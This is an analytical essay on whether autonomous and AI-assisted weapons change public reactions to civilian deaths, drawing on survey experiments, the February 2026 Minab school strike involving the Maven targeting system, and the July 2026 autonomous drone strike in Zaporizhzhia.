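| What participants read about the risk | Share who preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| The risk is the same for both drones | About 13% |
| The risk is modestly higher with the human pilot | About 60% |
| The risk is much higher with the human pilot | About 65% |

The researchers published only the first percentage, and the others are calculated from the odds ratios they reported between groups. The difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant.

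When the risks were equal, most people preferred a human pilot, either because they thought it was worse for a machine to kill a civilian or because they did not believe the risks were really equal. But a majority chose the machine when it was modestly more accurate. They would not have done so if they had counted a death caused by a machine as three times as bad as one caused by a pilot, so their *k* was probably not much above one. About a third of participants preferred the pilot even when the machine was much more accurate.

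Much of the initial aversion to autonomous drones seems to come from expecting them to make more errors. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, people who had read no risk figures put the chance of misidentification at around 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Those who thought the autonomous drone was more accurate were more likely to choose it, but people who thought the two were about equally accurate still tended to prefer the piloted one. An army that had credible error rates might therefore win support by publishing them.

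Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, tested the same idea in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about risk changed opinions in similar ways in all four countries, though overall support was higher in China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. People therefore value accuracy outside the United States too, and also when the target is not a terrorist group.

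People's preferences before a strike may not predict their reactions to one. Those who accept a small risk of killing civilians might feel very differently when they see a photograph of the child who died. *Algorithmic Aversion?* also cites psychological research suggesting that people forgive human errors much more readily than machine errors, which supports Hilliker's prediction. Another limitation is that participants in most of the experiments read a short invented story on a screen while safe at home, often in a country that might carry out such attacks. These experiments did not include the villagers, whose support would matter most in a counterinsurgency.

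Distance could also make the attackers' public care less. Perry World House's *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* describes an argument that remote weapons dehumanise their targets and so increase support for killing them. If that is right, *k* could be below one among voters at home but well above one in the town where the robot stands. According to the essay, researchers had not tested the argument empirically.

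### Who gets the blame for a mistake

Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) report the experiments closest to Hilliker's question in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*. In three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans, they varied how much a drone did by itself and measured how much people blamed its operator when a mistake killed civilians. The more autonomous the drone was, the less people blamed the operator and the less they trusted the operator.

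Putting a human in the loop therefore seems to increase the blame on the person who approves the shot. This is unsurprising, since an operator who made the decision deserves more blame than one who only watched. But it doesn't show what happens to the total blame. In an invented example, people assign the operator 60 units of blame and the government 40 for a mistaken killing that a human approved. With an autonomous weapon, the operator's share falls to 10. If people transfer the other 50 units to the government, its share rises to 90 and the operation loses much more support, as Hilliker expects. If they blame the manufacturer or bad luck instead, the government's share stays at 40, so human approval adds to the operator's blame without protecting the government's reputation.

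Zwald and colleagues' finding about operators is consistent with either outcome. To distinguish between the two, researchers would have to ask the same people how much they blame the operator, the commander, the manufacturer and the government, and whether they still support the operation. The last question matters most for Hilliker's argument, because people can blame an operator harshly and still want the war to continue.

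*Algorithmic Aversion?* offers some indirect evidence. In another survey, of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone than by a remote-controlled one, and 55% thought the same about assigning moral responsibility. These beliefs did not predict which drone people preferred. In the main experiment, one group read that officers in the chain of command would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians. This group was no more willing to choose the autonomous drone than people who read the same risk figures without this promise. Promising to hold commanders responsible may be right, but it probably won't make autonomous weapons more popular.

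The findings on reliability also differ. Zwald and colleagues found that the degree of autonomy had little effect on whether people trusted a system to be reliable, but the 300 people in the survey of expected errors thought the autonomous drone was considerably riskier. Those 300 rated both drones side by side, which may have made the difference more noticeable. After a real killing, people would usually hear about only one weapon, unless a politician or journalist asked whether a human would have made the same mistake.

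In an Afghan village, how blame is shared among the foreigners might make little difference, because the operator, the commander and the government that sent them would all belong to the same outside group. Blaming the operator could help only if local people thought the army would treat the killing as one person's fault and punish that person, and if they heard about the punishment.

### Third countries and weapons that seldom kill

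There is less evidence about people in countries that are neither attacking nor under attack. *Disappearing the Dead*, a 2004 report, describes a Pew Research Center poll taken after the invasion of Iraq. In 13 of the 21 countries surveyed, most people thought the United States had not tried hard enough to limit casualties. Support for the United States also declined worldwide, but many people had opposed the war for other reasons. The poll can't show how much of the decline came from civilian deaths, or how much larger the decline would have been if machines had caused those deaths.

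Newer surveys include more countries, although some of them might use autonomous weapons themselves. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, and varied both how lethal a military use of AI was and how much control people kept. Respondents' unease was mainly about fully autonomous lethal force. This gives some support to both of Hilliker's remedies, since keeping a person in control or making the system less lethal would each move it away from what worries people most.

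However, unease about a type of system is different from anger about a particular death, and none of these experiments compares reactions to a death from a gun with reactions to one from a non-lethal weapon. People might be less angry if a Taser killed a schoolteacher than if a machine gun did, because the army had evidently tried not to kill anyone. They might be angrier, though, if officers had promised the weapon was safe.

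Such an experiment would be fairly easy to design. Everyone would read about the same driver dying at the same gate. In one version a soldier fires, in another a robot fires after a person approves, and in a third an autonomous robot fires. Half the readers of each version would be told that the weapon was a gun and half that it was a Taser, with the driver outside the car. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support for the operation from 50% to 40% between any two of the six resulting groups, researchers would need about 385 people in each, or roughly 2,300 in total. Lyall and colleagues interviewed more people than that during a war, so researchers could run the experiment in a country with foreign troops as well as in the country that sent them.

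Researchers can study how the public reacts to actual deaths by looking at real strikes, such as those in Minab and Zaporizhzhia in 2026. But they cannot repeat those strikes with a different person or machine making the decision.

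## The school strike at Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media had reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, but in April Minab's prosecutor put the total at 156.

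The strike happened on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. The staff had just learned that a war had begun and were sending the children home. Many of the bereaved parents said the strike came half an hour or less after the first notice that the school was closing. A teacher who survived said the second missile hit less than a minute after the first.

### Is a Tomahawk an autonomous weapon?

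A Tomahawk, the type of missile that hit the school, steers itself to coordinates that people have chosen when it is fired at a building. It doesn't select a target, so under the Pentagon's 2023 directive it is at most semi-autonomous. Hilliker listed the Tomahawk among autonomous lethal systems. If that were right, Minab would be an example of the danger the 2010 paper warned about. An older anti-ship version of the missile came closer to Hilliker's description, because it used its own radar to search an area of sea for ships.

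By the time of the Minab strike, the US military had already adopted one of Hilliker's remedies, human control. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*.

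This approval applied to a place, whereas an operator's approval at a gate applies to a person on a screen. A Tomahawk flies at roughly the speed of an airliner, so one launched from 500 kilometres away takes more than half an hour to arrive, and the scene may change in that time.

Cruise missiles have no non-lethal version, but the timing of a strike can lower the chance that a mistaken shot kills, which is the same term a Taser lowers in the formula for deaths at the gate. At night, the same mistake would probably have destroyed an empty school. Commanders may have reasons not to wait until night, since they may want to hit a real base while it is full, and the first strikes of a war depend on surprise.

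### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. The IRGC's naval installation was still less than 100 yards (91 metres) away. By 2018, satellite images of the school showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

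An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, as The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains, citing the Los Angeles Times. People reviewed the building several times after that without correcting its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

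According to The New York Times (2026), officers at Central Command created the coordinates for the strike using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the site was probably on a list of Iranian targets that the United States had compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise that list, but a lawyer who sees a site labelled "IRGC facility" has no reason to object.

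### What Maven contributed

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, gathers military data in one program and helps staff plan strikes. Citing Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that in Iran, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into a shared picture of the battlefield. Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed how to attack it and with what munitions.

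Maven can suggest targets too. Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, said that Maven recommended the school as one of the sites to attack on the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). They also said that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much, the kind of automation bias that affected the Patriot crews. Work on lists of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars.

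Albergotti's sources had said in March that people were to blame, because analysts had chosen the target in advance. Both accounts can be true, since people had put the site on a long list of possible targets and Maven then recommended it for the first day. The recommendation added no evidence that the building was military, but a busy officer may have taken it as independent confirmation.

The role of Anthropic's language model Claude, which was part of Maven, is less clear. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas Albergotti says it scanned and summarised documents.

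Maven also has software that recognises objects in images. According to Pentagon data from 2024 cited by Air Force Times, the software identified about 60% of objects correctly, and less than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, while human analysts identified 84% correctly. Such errors probably had little to do with the Minab strike, where the mistake came from a label in a database. Albergotti argues that software might have prevented the strike by comparing old satellite images with new ones, or by searching the internet, where the school was easy to find.

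### Five chances to notice

Several human checks could have caught the mistake:

| Check | What it could have revealed | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the target database | The wall, the separate entrance and the playground | An analyst noticed the changes, but nobody corrected the entry |
| Vetting the intelligence, an optional step | The age of the data | It is unclear whether Central Command did this |
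| A review 24 to 48 hours before the strike | Differences between old and new images | This is usual practice, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison of images |
| An assessment by civilian-harm specialists | Civilians at the site or nearby | The specialists did not assess the site |
| Approval by senior commanders | Warnings that the intelligence was out of date | The commanders bypassed the warnings |

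The last row comes from Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, which says commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings appeared in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

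CNN's account is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's, in which some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab and it did not. Perhaps the alerts showed only that many records were old, without identifying anything odd about this one. The full report might explain the discrepancy. If CNN's sources are right, software that flags problems, which Ramos wants and which might have saved Flight 655, is not enough when commanders can dismiss its warnings.

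The specialists were missing because the Trump administration had ended a Pentagon programme to reduce civilian harm. The programme, which started in 2022 and ended in 2025, called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that, according to current and former officials, the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. Central Command's own team shrank from ten people to one, according to Erfan.

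### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is about 42 an hour, so a single commander who approved each one as it came up would have had 86 seconds per target, without a break. Checks made in advance allow more time:

*time per target = number of reviewers × working time of each reviewer ÷ number of targets*

Suppose the reviewers start 48 hours before the first strike and each works 12 hours a day, which gives each of them 1,440 minutes. Suppose also, as in the table, that a basic check takes ten minutes, enough to compare an old satellite image with a recent one and search for the place online.

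| Reviewers | Time for each of 1,000 targets | Targets they can check at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 144 |
| 7 | 10.1 minutes | All |
| 10 | 14.4 minutes | All |

The original team of ten could therefore have given every target a basic check, but the one remaining specialist could have checked only about one in seven. Spending a full hour on each target would have taken 42 people. The real workload was different, because other people also reviewed targets and many targets were presumably far from any civilians.

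Warnings about old data can help a small team decide which targets to check. If 100 of the 1,000 targets carried a warning, one person could spend 14 minutes on each of those 100. But if most of the list was out of date, nearly every target would carry a warning, and the warnings would save no time.

A faster pace leads to more mistaken strikes because more targets with wrong records come up for review and there is less time to catch each one. In an invented example, 1% of the records are wrong, and a lone reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones with 14 minutes per target but only 20% with 1.4 minutes. With 100 targets at 14 minutes each, an average of one record is wrong and 0.2 mistaken strikes go ahead. With 1,000 targets at 1.4 minutes each, an average of ten records are wrong and eight mistaken strikes go ahead, which is 40 times as many.

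Staffing, as well as faster software, contributed to the shortage of time. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was Project Maven's first director, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. According to The Decoder, he also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

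The school had stood in the same place for years, and the United States chose the day the war began, so someone could have checked the entry in any of the preceding months. Alternatively, the commanders could have left doubtful sites for the second week. Guards at a gate have less time, because they must decide before an approaching car reaches them.

### Officials, the UN mission and Palantir

The Pentagon had still not published its findings by late October 2026. It had said little more than that the investigation was continuing and, by June, that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the IRGC base. Almost everything known about the internal review comes from unnamed officials, who may have reasons to shift blame. Intelligence officers can blame commanders, and commanders can blame old data or software. But the claim that the data were outdated is fairly well supported, because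 several news organisations reported it independently.

A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by directing an attack at a civilian building. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would need. Honestly mistaking a civilian building for a military one is usually a defence, but whether it applies could depend on how much the commanders knew about the age of their intelligence. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) makes a different legal argument, that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

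Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The wrong label did come from the government, but a system that recommends targets encourages its users to believe that somebody has checked those targets, and some of the staff apparently believed this.

David Petraeus, the retired general who commanded American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, said at a conference in India on 23 October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting but a human had made the final decision. This was his own assessment rather than a finding of the inquiry, though it is consistent with Cooper's statement. Bloomberg also described Maven as informing a human decision. There is therefore little dispute that a person approved the strike, but it is still unknown what that person saw or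 how long they spent on the decision.

Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, places Minab in a long history of similar American errors. In 2015 a strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people. In August 2021 American forces misidentified ten civilians, seven of them children, and killed them in another strike. Removing Maven would not have corrected the database, but it might have forced Central Command to attack fewer places on the first day.

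### Denials, and the search for someone to blame

President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike, a claim that Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* traces to unverified intelligence. He later said he wasn't certain who was responsible, and then that he would accept the results of the investigation, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*.

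An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Within a week, the first two stages of the usual damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible. Yet in July Trump told Fox News that there might never be a conclusive report. He conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but suggested without evidence that images of missile fragments at the school could be "AI generated".

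After Flight 655, Washington's first false statements came from a crew that believed them, and the government published its findings 47 days after the attack. The president's denials about Minab continued after the military had evidence against them, and the government had still not published a report 237 days after the strike. An investigating officer from outside Central Command had submitted a first version in April. One official told Cohen that the report was delayed because the failures were complex and went back years. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections.

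Much of the early suspicion fell on AI. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what role AI was playing in choosing targets. Albergotti describes an immediate rush to blame it. Even in September, the headline on Erfan's article was that the Pentagon blamed AI, although the article listed old intelligence and staff cuts as causes equal to AI.

This is a problem for Hilliker's proposal, in which human approval is meant to protect an operation's reputation as well as civilians. The public can't see an approval, and people who know that software helped pick the target may attribute the killing to the machine no matter who signed the order. They may also blame the officer. An army that wants credit for human control would probably have to show what its reviewers looked at.

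It is hard to say how much the strike reduced support for the war. The strike happened on the war's first day, so pollsters could not compare support before and after it, and people had many other reasons to support or oppose the war.

### What changed afterwards

The effects on policy were limited. In March the Pentagon opened a formal investigation and made Maven a permanent programme. About two dozen Democratic senators later demanded the investigation's findings. According to Hudson, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. By contrast, the Army had kept three SWORDS robots behind sandbags because one had moved without a command, although they had hurt nobody. Maven was already central to how the military fought, and the Pentagon could attribute the error to old data, which may be why it kept the system.

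Palantir added functions to Maven to "re-review underlying intelligence", look for reasons to disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies that people had missed. This suggests that such a check was technically feasible, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective. The check's value will depend on how many false alarms it produces and whether commanders can ignore it.

Central Command let only a handful of officers see the investigators' interviews, Cohen's sources said, although the interviews could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. An American official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage.

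### Somalia after Maven's arrival

Maven was in use long before the Iran war. The Pentagon began Project Maven to train software to recognise people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Google worked on it until 2018, when it withdrew after protests and Palantir replaced it. In December 2017 the software reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where American special forces were stationed. The United States had been carrying out raids and drone strikes in Somalia for over a decade, mainly against the insurgents of al-Shabaab.

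In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis that Airwars and The Intercept published together in November 2026, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven's introduction, and found no evidence that the system had reduced it. Shabibi was testing the claim by supporters of military AI that it makes targeting more accurate and spares civilians.

The lack of visible improvement is a fair challenge to the supporters' claim, but it is much harder to show that Maven caused the increase. The military keeps secret how many strikes used the software, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without it. At about the same time, in March 2017, Trump also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and strikes became more frequent, which could have raised the number of deaths even without Maven.

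Deaths can also rise while accuracy improves. Suppose 20 strikes kill ten civilians in one year, and 40 strikes kill 16 the next year, after new software arrives. Deaths have risen by 60%, but deaths per strike have fallen from 0.5 to 0.4. An officer could truthfully report that the software had made each strike safer, even though six more civilians had died than the year before. If the software made the extra strikes possible, it would also have contributed to the increase in deaths.

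Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in which Maven's part is clearer. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, who survived, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and a person misjudged who was in it.

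## The autonomous drone strike in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

Software appears to have made the final choice of target in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, whereas at Minab people chose the building and the missiles flew to its coordinates. On the morning of 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone was heading for a petrol station when it hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. The New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) revealed the software's role seven weeks later. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Washington think tank CSIS, told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

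### What people set and what the software chose

The drone was a Molniya, which looks like a model aeroplane. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites the Molniya as an example of a weapon that began with civilian engineers outside the official defence industry.

Before launch, operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and loaded images of the terrain along the route. Its makers had already trained the software to recognise certain kinds of object, including propane tanks. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, says they did this in virtual reality. In flight, an onboard computer compared landmarks in the camera's view with the stored images to stay on course. Near the station, the drone chose its exact target by itself, most likely the tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an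 experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) explains that it never reached its target because it failed to get round a nearby building.

The software therefore played a fairly small part in the decision. It could choose a tank over a pump, but people had already chosen to strike a place where drivers stop and get out of their cars. The drone's fatal error was in flying, and nothing in the Ukrainian account suggests that the software mistook a person for a tank.

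### Evidence from the wreckage

There is good evidence that nobody was steering the drones. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian news site, reports that they had cameras but no antennas. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which sent out radio signals.

The evidence that the drone selected a target, rather than flying without a pilot to fixed coordinates, comes from its computer. This was a Jetson Orin module, which costs a few hundred dollars and is made by the American company Nvidia. Ukrainian officials said the data was unencrypted, so they could read in the code which kinds of target the drone's makers had trained it to attack.

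Outsiders have not been able to check this. The officials showed reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were Jetson Orins, but the photographs don't show what the computers were doing. According to The Insider, Ukrainian intelligence also found the same type of module in a new Russian cruise missile. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article.

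Other reports make the Ukrainian account more believable. *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) described such drones over the city three days before the strike, and Ukraine says the Russian tests there began in May. CSIS describes another Russian drone, the V2U, that has no parts for communicating with an operator and appears to select targets on its own.

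### Would a pilot have spared them?

Human approval protects civilians at the gate because the operator can catch a mistake. In Zaporizhzhia, most of the danger came from the choice of targets. Local air-defence officials say Russia has aimed its autonomous drones at petrol pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres.

A pilot ordered to hit the tanks would probably have tried to hit them. With a live picture, the pilot might have steered round the building, and the three people who died might have survived. But the drone would then have exploded beside the fuel, which might have killed more people. Even the near miss left two dead and nine injured, including a boy of eight, according to an official count reported on the evening of the strike by Головне в Україні (2026), a Ukrainian news site.

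Other Russian pilots' behaviour gives little reason to expect that the pilot would have turned away on seeing customers at the pumps, though this was possible. Infobae's *Putin intenta sembrar pánico con “safaris” de drones rusos contra civiles* (2026) describes "safaris" in Zaporizhzhia, in which pilots hunt civilians with FPV drones, small aircraft that they steer until the moment of impact by watching a live video feed. The same tactic has killed hundreds of people in Kherson, another Ukrainian city.

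Human approval therefore saves civilians only if the person giving it wants to save them. Hilliker was writing for American officers and could assume they wanted to, because their campaigns depended on local support.

A simpler safeguard might have done more. If the warhead armed only once the drone had a clear path to its target, a drone that crashed into a wall would break without scattering shrapnel. This would not protect anyone at the station, and Russia has a reason not to do it, because investigators learned a great deal from the drones that failed to explode.

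Defenders can also make explosions less likely to kill. Večernji list's *FOTO Rusi ih neprestano gađaju, pa su povukli nesvakidašnji potez* reports that in Kyiv, the oil company Ukrnafta has begun to surround its petrol stations with metal cages full of stones to contain fragments. The cages shield people on the pavement whether a pilot or a computer chose the target, but they do not protect customers inside or anyone near a drone that explodes outside the barrier.

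### Jamming and the missing pilot

An ordinary attack drone sends video to its pilot by radio and receives commands back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and once the noise drowns out the signal, the pilot can no longer steer. The link is often weakest just before impact, when the drone has dropped low and buildings or hills block the signal.

Both armies first dealt with lost signals by automating only the end of the flight. The pilot picks a target, the software locks on to it, and the drone finishes the attack even if the signal disappears. A drone without an antenna goes further, since it has no link to jam or take over, as dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia* points out. It also protects pilots, who have become prime targets in Ukraine.

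| Type of drone | What a person chooses | What the software does | Effect of jamming the control link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted by radio | The exact target, up to the moment of impact | Helps to keep the drone stable | The pilot loses control |
| Piloted through a fibre-optic cable | The exact target, up to the moment of impact | Helps to keep the drone stable | None |
| Last-stage guidance | The exact target, on a screen during the flight | Steers to that target | None once the software has locked on |
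| Zaporizhzhia drone | The petrol station, before launch | Navigates, then picks an object at the station | None, as there is no link |
| Bakhmut test drones | An area, before launch | Searches the area and attacks what it finds | None, as the drones had cut their link |

Under the Pentagon's definitions, last-stage guidance is semi-autonomous because an operator has selected the target. The Zaporizhzhia drone is closer to the boundary, since someone selected the petrol station but not the tank.

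Jamming doesn't force an army to give up the pilot, because a pilot can watch through the cable until impact. But the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so an army that wants both long range and protection from jamming has a stronger reason to choose autonomy.

Radio silence also endangers people on the ground. Zakharchenko reports that conventional drone detectors may not give early warning of the new Molniyas. Even if the software chose the same targets as a pilot would, people might have less time to take cover.

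### Hit rates with automatic guidance

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation makes a drone strike three to four times more likely to succeed. This implies that at most about a third of drones without it hit their targets. The range at which drones can recognise a target has also increased, from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in the best conditions.

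In an invented example, 20% of drones hit their targets without automatic guidance and 70% with it, which is 3.5 times as many. The table shows what happens if an army takes advantage of this improvement to use fewer drones or to destroy more targets.

| | Drones sent | Hits | Drones that miss or crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without automatic guidance | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| With it, for the same number of hits | 29 | 20 | 9 |
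| With it, for the same number of drones | 100 | 70 | 30 |

Civilians benefit in both cases if the targets are tanks in a field, because fewer drones go astray. But if the targets are petrol stations in a city, a hit can kill as many people as a crash. The army that keeps sending 100 drones then replaces 50 crashes with 50 hits, which may not reduce civilian deaths.

The CSIS figure measures how often drones succeed, not how well software chooses targets. An army should be able to get most of the gain by letting a pilot pick the target and automating only the final approach. To justify letting software pick the target too, it would need to know how many more attacks would succeed and how often the software would pick the wrong target. Neither figure seems to be public.

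### The test near Bakhmut

Two years before the Zaporizhzhia strike, a Ukrainian test reportedly gave software much more control. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which summarises a New Scientist article, says that ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that they killed two Russian soldiers.

The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", he said of the selected area, as quoted in Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024, and notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it.

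Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in showing that autonomy works. He wants Ukraine to drop its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, and he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only for the last step. His drones had cut their link, so they could not have sent live video of the two deaths. Someone must have confirmed the deaths another way, perhaps with a separate drone.

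If the account is accurate, the instruction to destroy everything was acceptable, if at all, only because almost everyone in the area was a soldier. A drone that followed it would also have attacked a resident who had stayed behind, or a wounded soldier with raised hands. The drones apparently did not have to distinguish civilians from soldiers, so the test provides little evidence about whether software can do so.

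Small Wars Journal warns that drones without a communications link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes unlawful attacks harder to prove and easier to deny. In Zaporizhzhia, the drone's unencrypted computer partly made up for this. Its code reportedly showed what the drone was built to attack, which the wreckage of a piloted drone might not have shown. Russia could prevent investigators from getting such evidence by encrypting the computers in future drones.

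### The same deaths, reported twice

In July, reporters and propagandists did not rush to tell the story of a rogue robot, although Hilliker had expected them to. The official count published on the evening of the strike did not mention AI, and the same page also listed 15 dead in Kyiv.

The Times article appeared on 24 August. Within about a day, CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) and, in Uruguay, El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026) had reported the story in South America. Ukrainian officials had announced the deaths seven weeks earlier, but readers now knew about the software. This supports what Hilliker predicted about attention.

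Ordinary attacks on petrol stations rarely get this kind of scrutiny. RFE/RL's *Russia Targets Ukrainian Gas Stations With Drone Strikes* (2026) reports that Russia destroyed more than 150 stations in three months with Geran-2s, a larger type of attack drone. Three days after the July strike, a drone hit another petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing one person and injuring three, according to the Ukrainian news agency УНН (2026).

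The comparison has two weaknesses. A long investigation in a famous newspaper reaches more people than a regional bulletin, whatever its subject. The story was also new, and a tenth strike of this kind would probably get much less coverage. Some outlets made it sound newer than it was. CNN Brasil presented the strike as apparently the first in which AI-operated equipment had killed anyone, although the Bakhmut test had been public since June.

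Attention is also different from the loss of support that Hilliker feared. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, called the drones "a risk for the whole world", which directs alarm at the technology as much as at Russia. Nvidia had to explain how its product had ended up in the drone, and said it could not track products after selling them. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* reported that the Russian authorities had not publicly acknowledged the incident. In November, Castellanos-Jankiewicz used the strike to argue for a treaty on autonomous weapons. None of this shows that Russia lost any support it still had in July.

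### When an attacker cares less about its reputation

The cost to public support in Hilliker's rule depends on how people react and on how much the army needs their support. In an invented example, both armies face a *k* of three, so a death does three times the damage if a machine chose the target:

| | Cost of a death with a pilot | Cost of a death without one | Extra cost of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
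| Army that depends on public support | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Army that cares a tenth as much | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If autonomy brings a military gain worth 5 units for each such death, only the second army will use it. Public outrage would then mainly restrain the armies that were already the most careful.

Russia's conduct fits the second row fairly well. A government that destroys dozens of petrol stations and whose pilots hunt civilians has little goodwill left to lose from one more strike. According to Infobae's headline, the aim of the "safaris" is to sow panic. If so, stories about machines that choose their own targets could even help Russia do that.

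Russia could still face other consequences. For example, the publicity could lead Western governments to act against the resellers who supply its chips. Export controls have not stopped the supply so far. The Insider reports that the module in the Russian cruise missile dated from March 2025, after sweeping restrictions had come into force.

Ukraine depends on its allies for weapons and money, so it has more to lose from damage to its reputation. This may help explain why it bans full autonomy in the final stage and has not confirmed the Bakhmut test. Still, Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister, told the Times that Ukraine had tested self-targeting systems in Russian-annexed Crimea. By late August there were no reports of deaths from those tests.

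### The Red Cross view and the case for precision

The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would clearly cover the Bakhmut drones. It fits the Zaporizhzhia strike less well, because the drone was searching for propane tanks and killed three people it was not targeting. The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict well enough. That rule might cover a drone that can't reliably avoid buildings in a city, although a piloted drone can crash there too.

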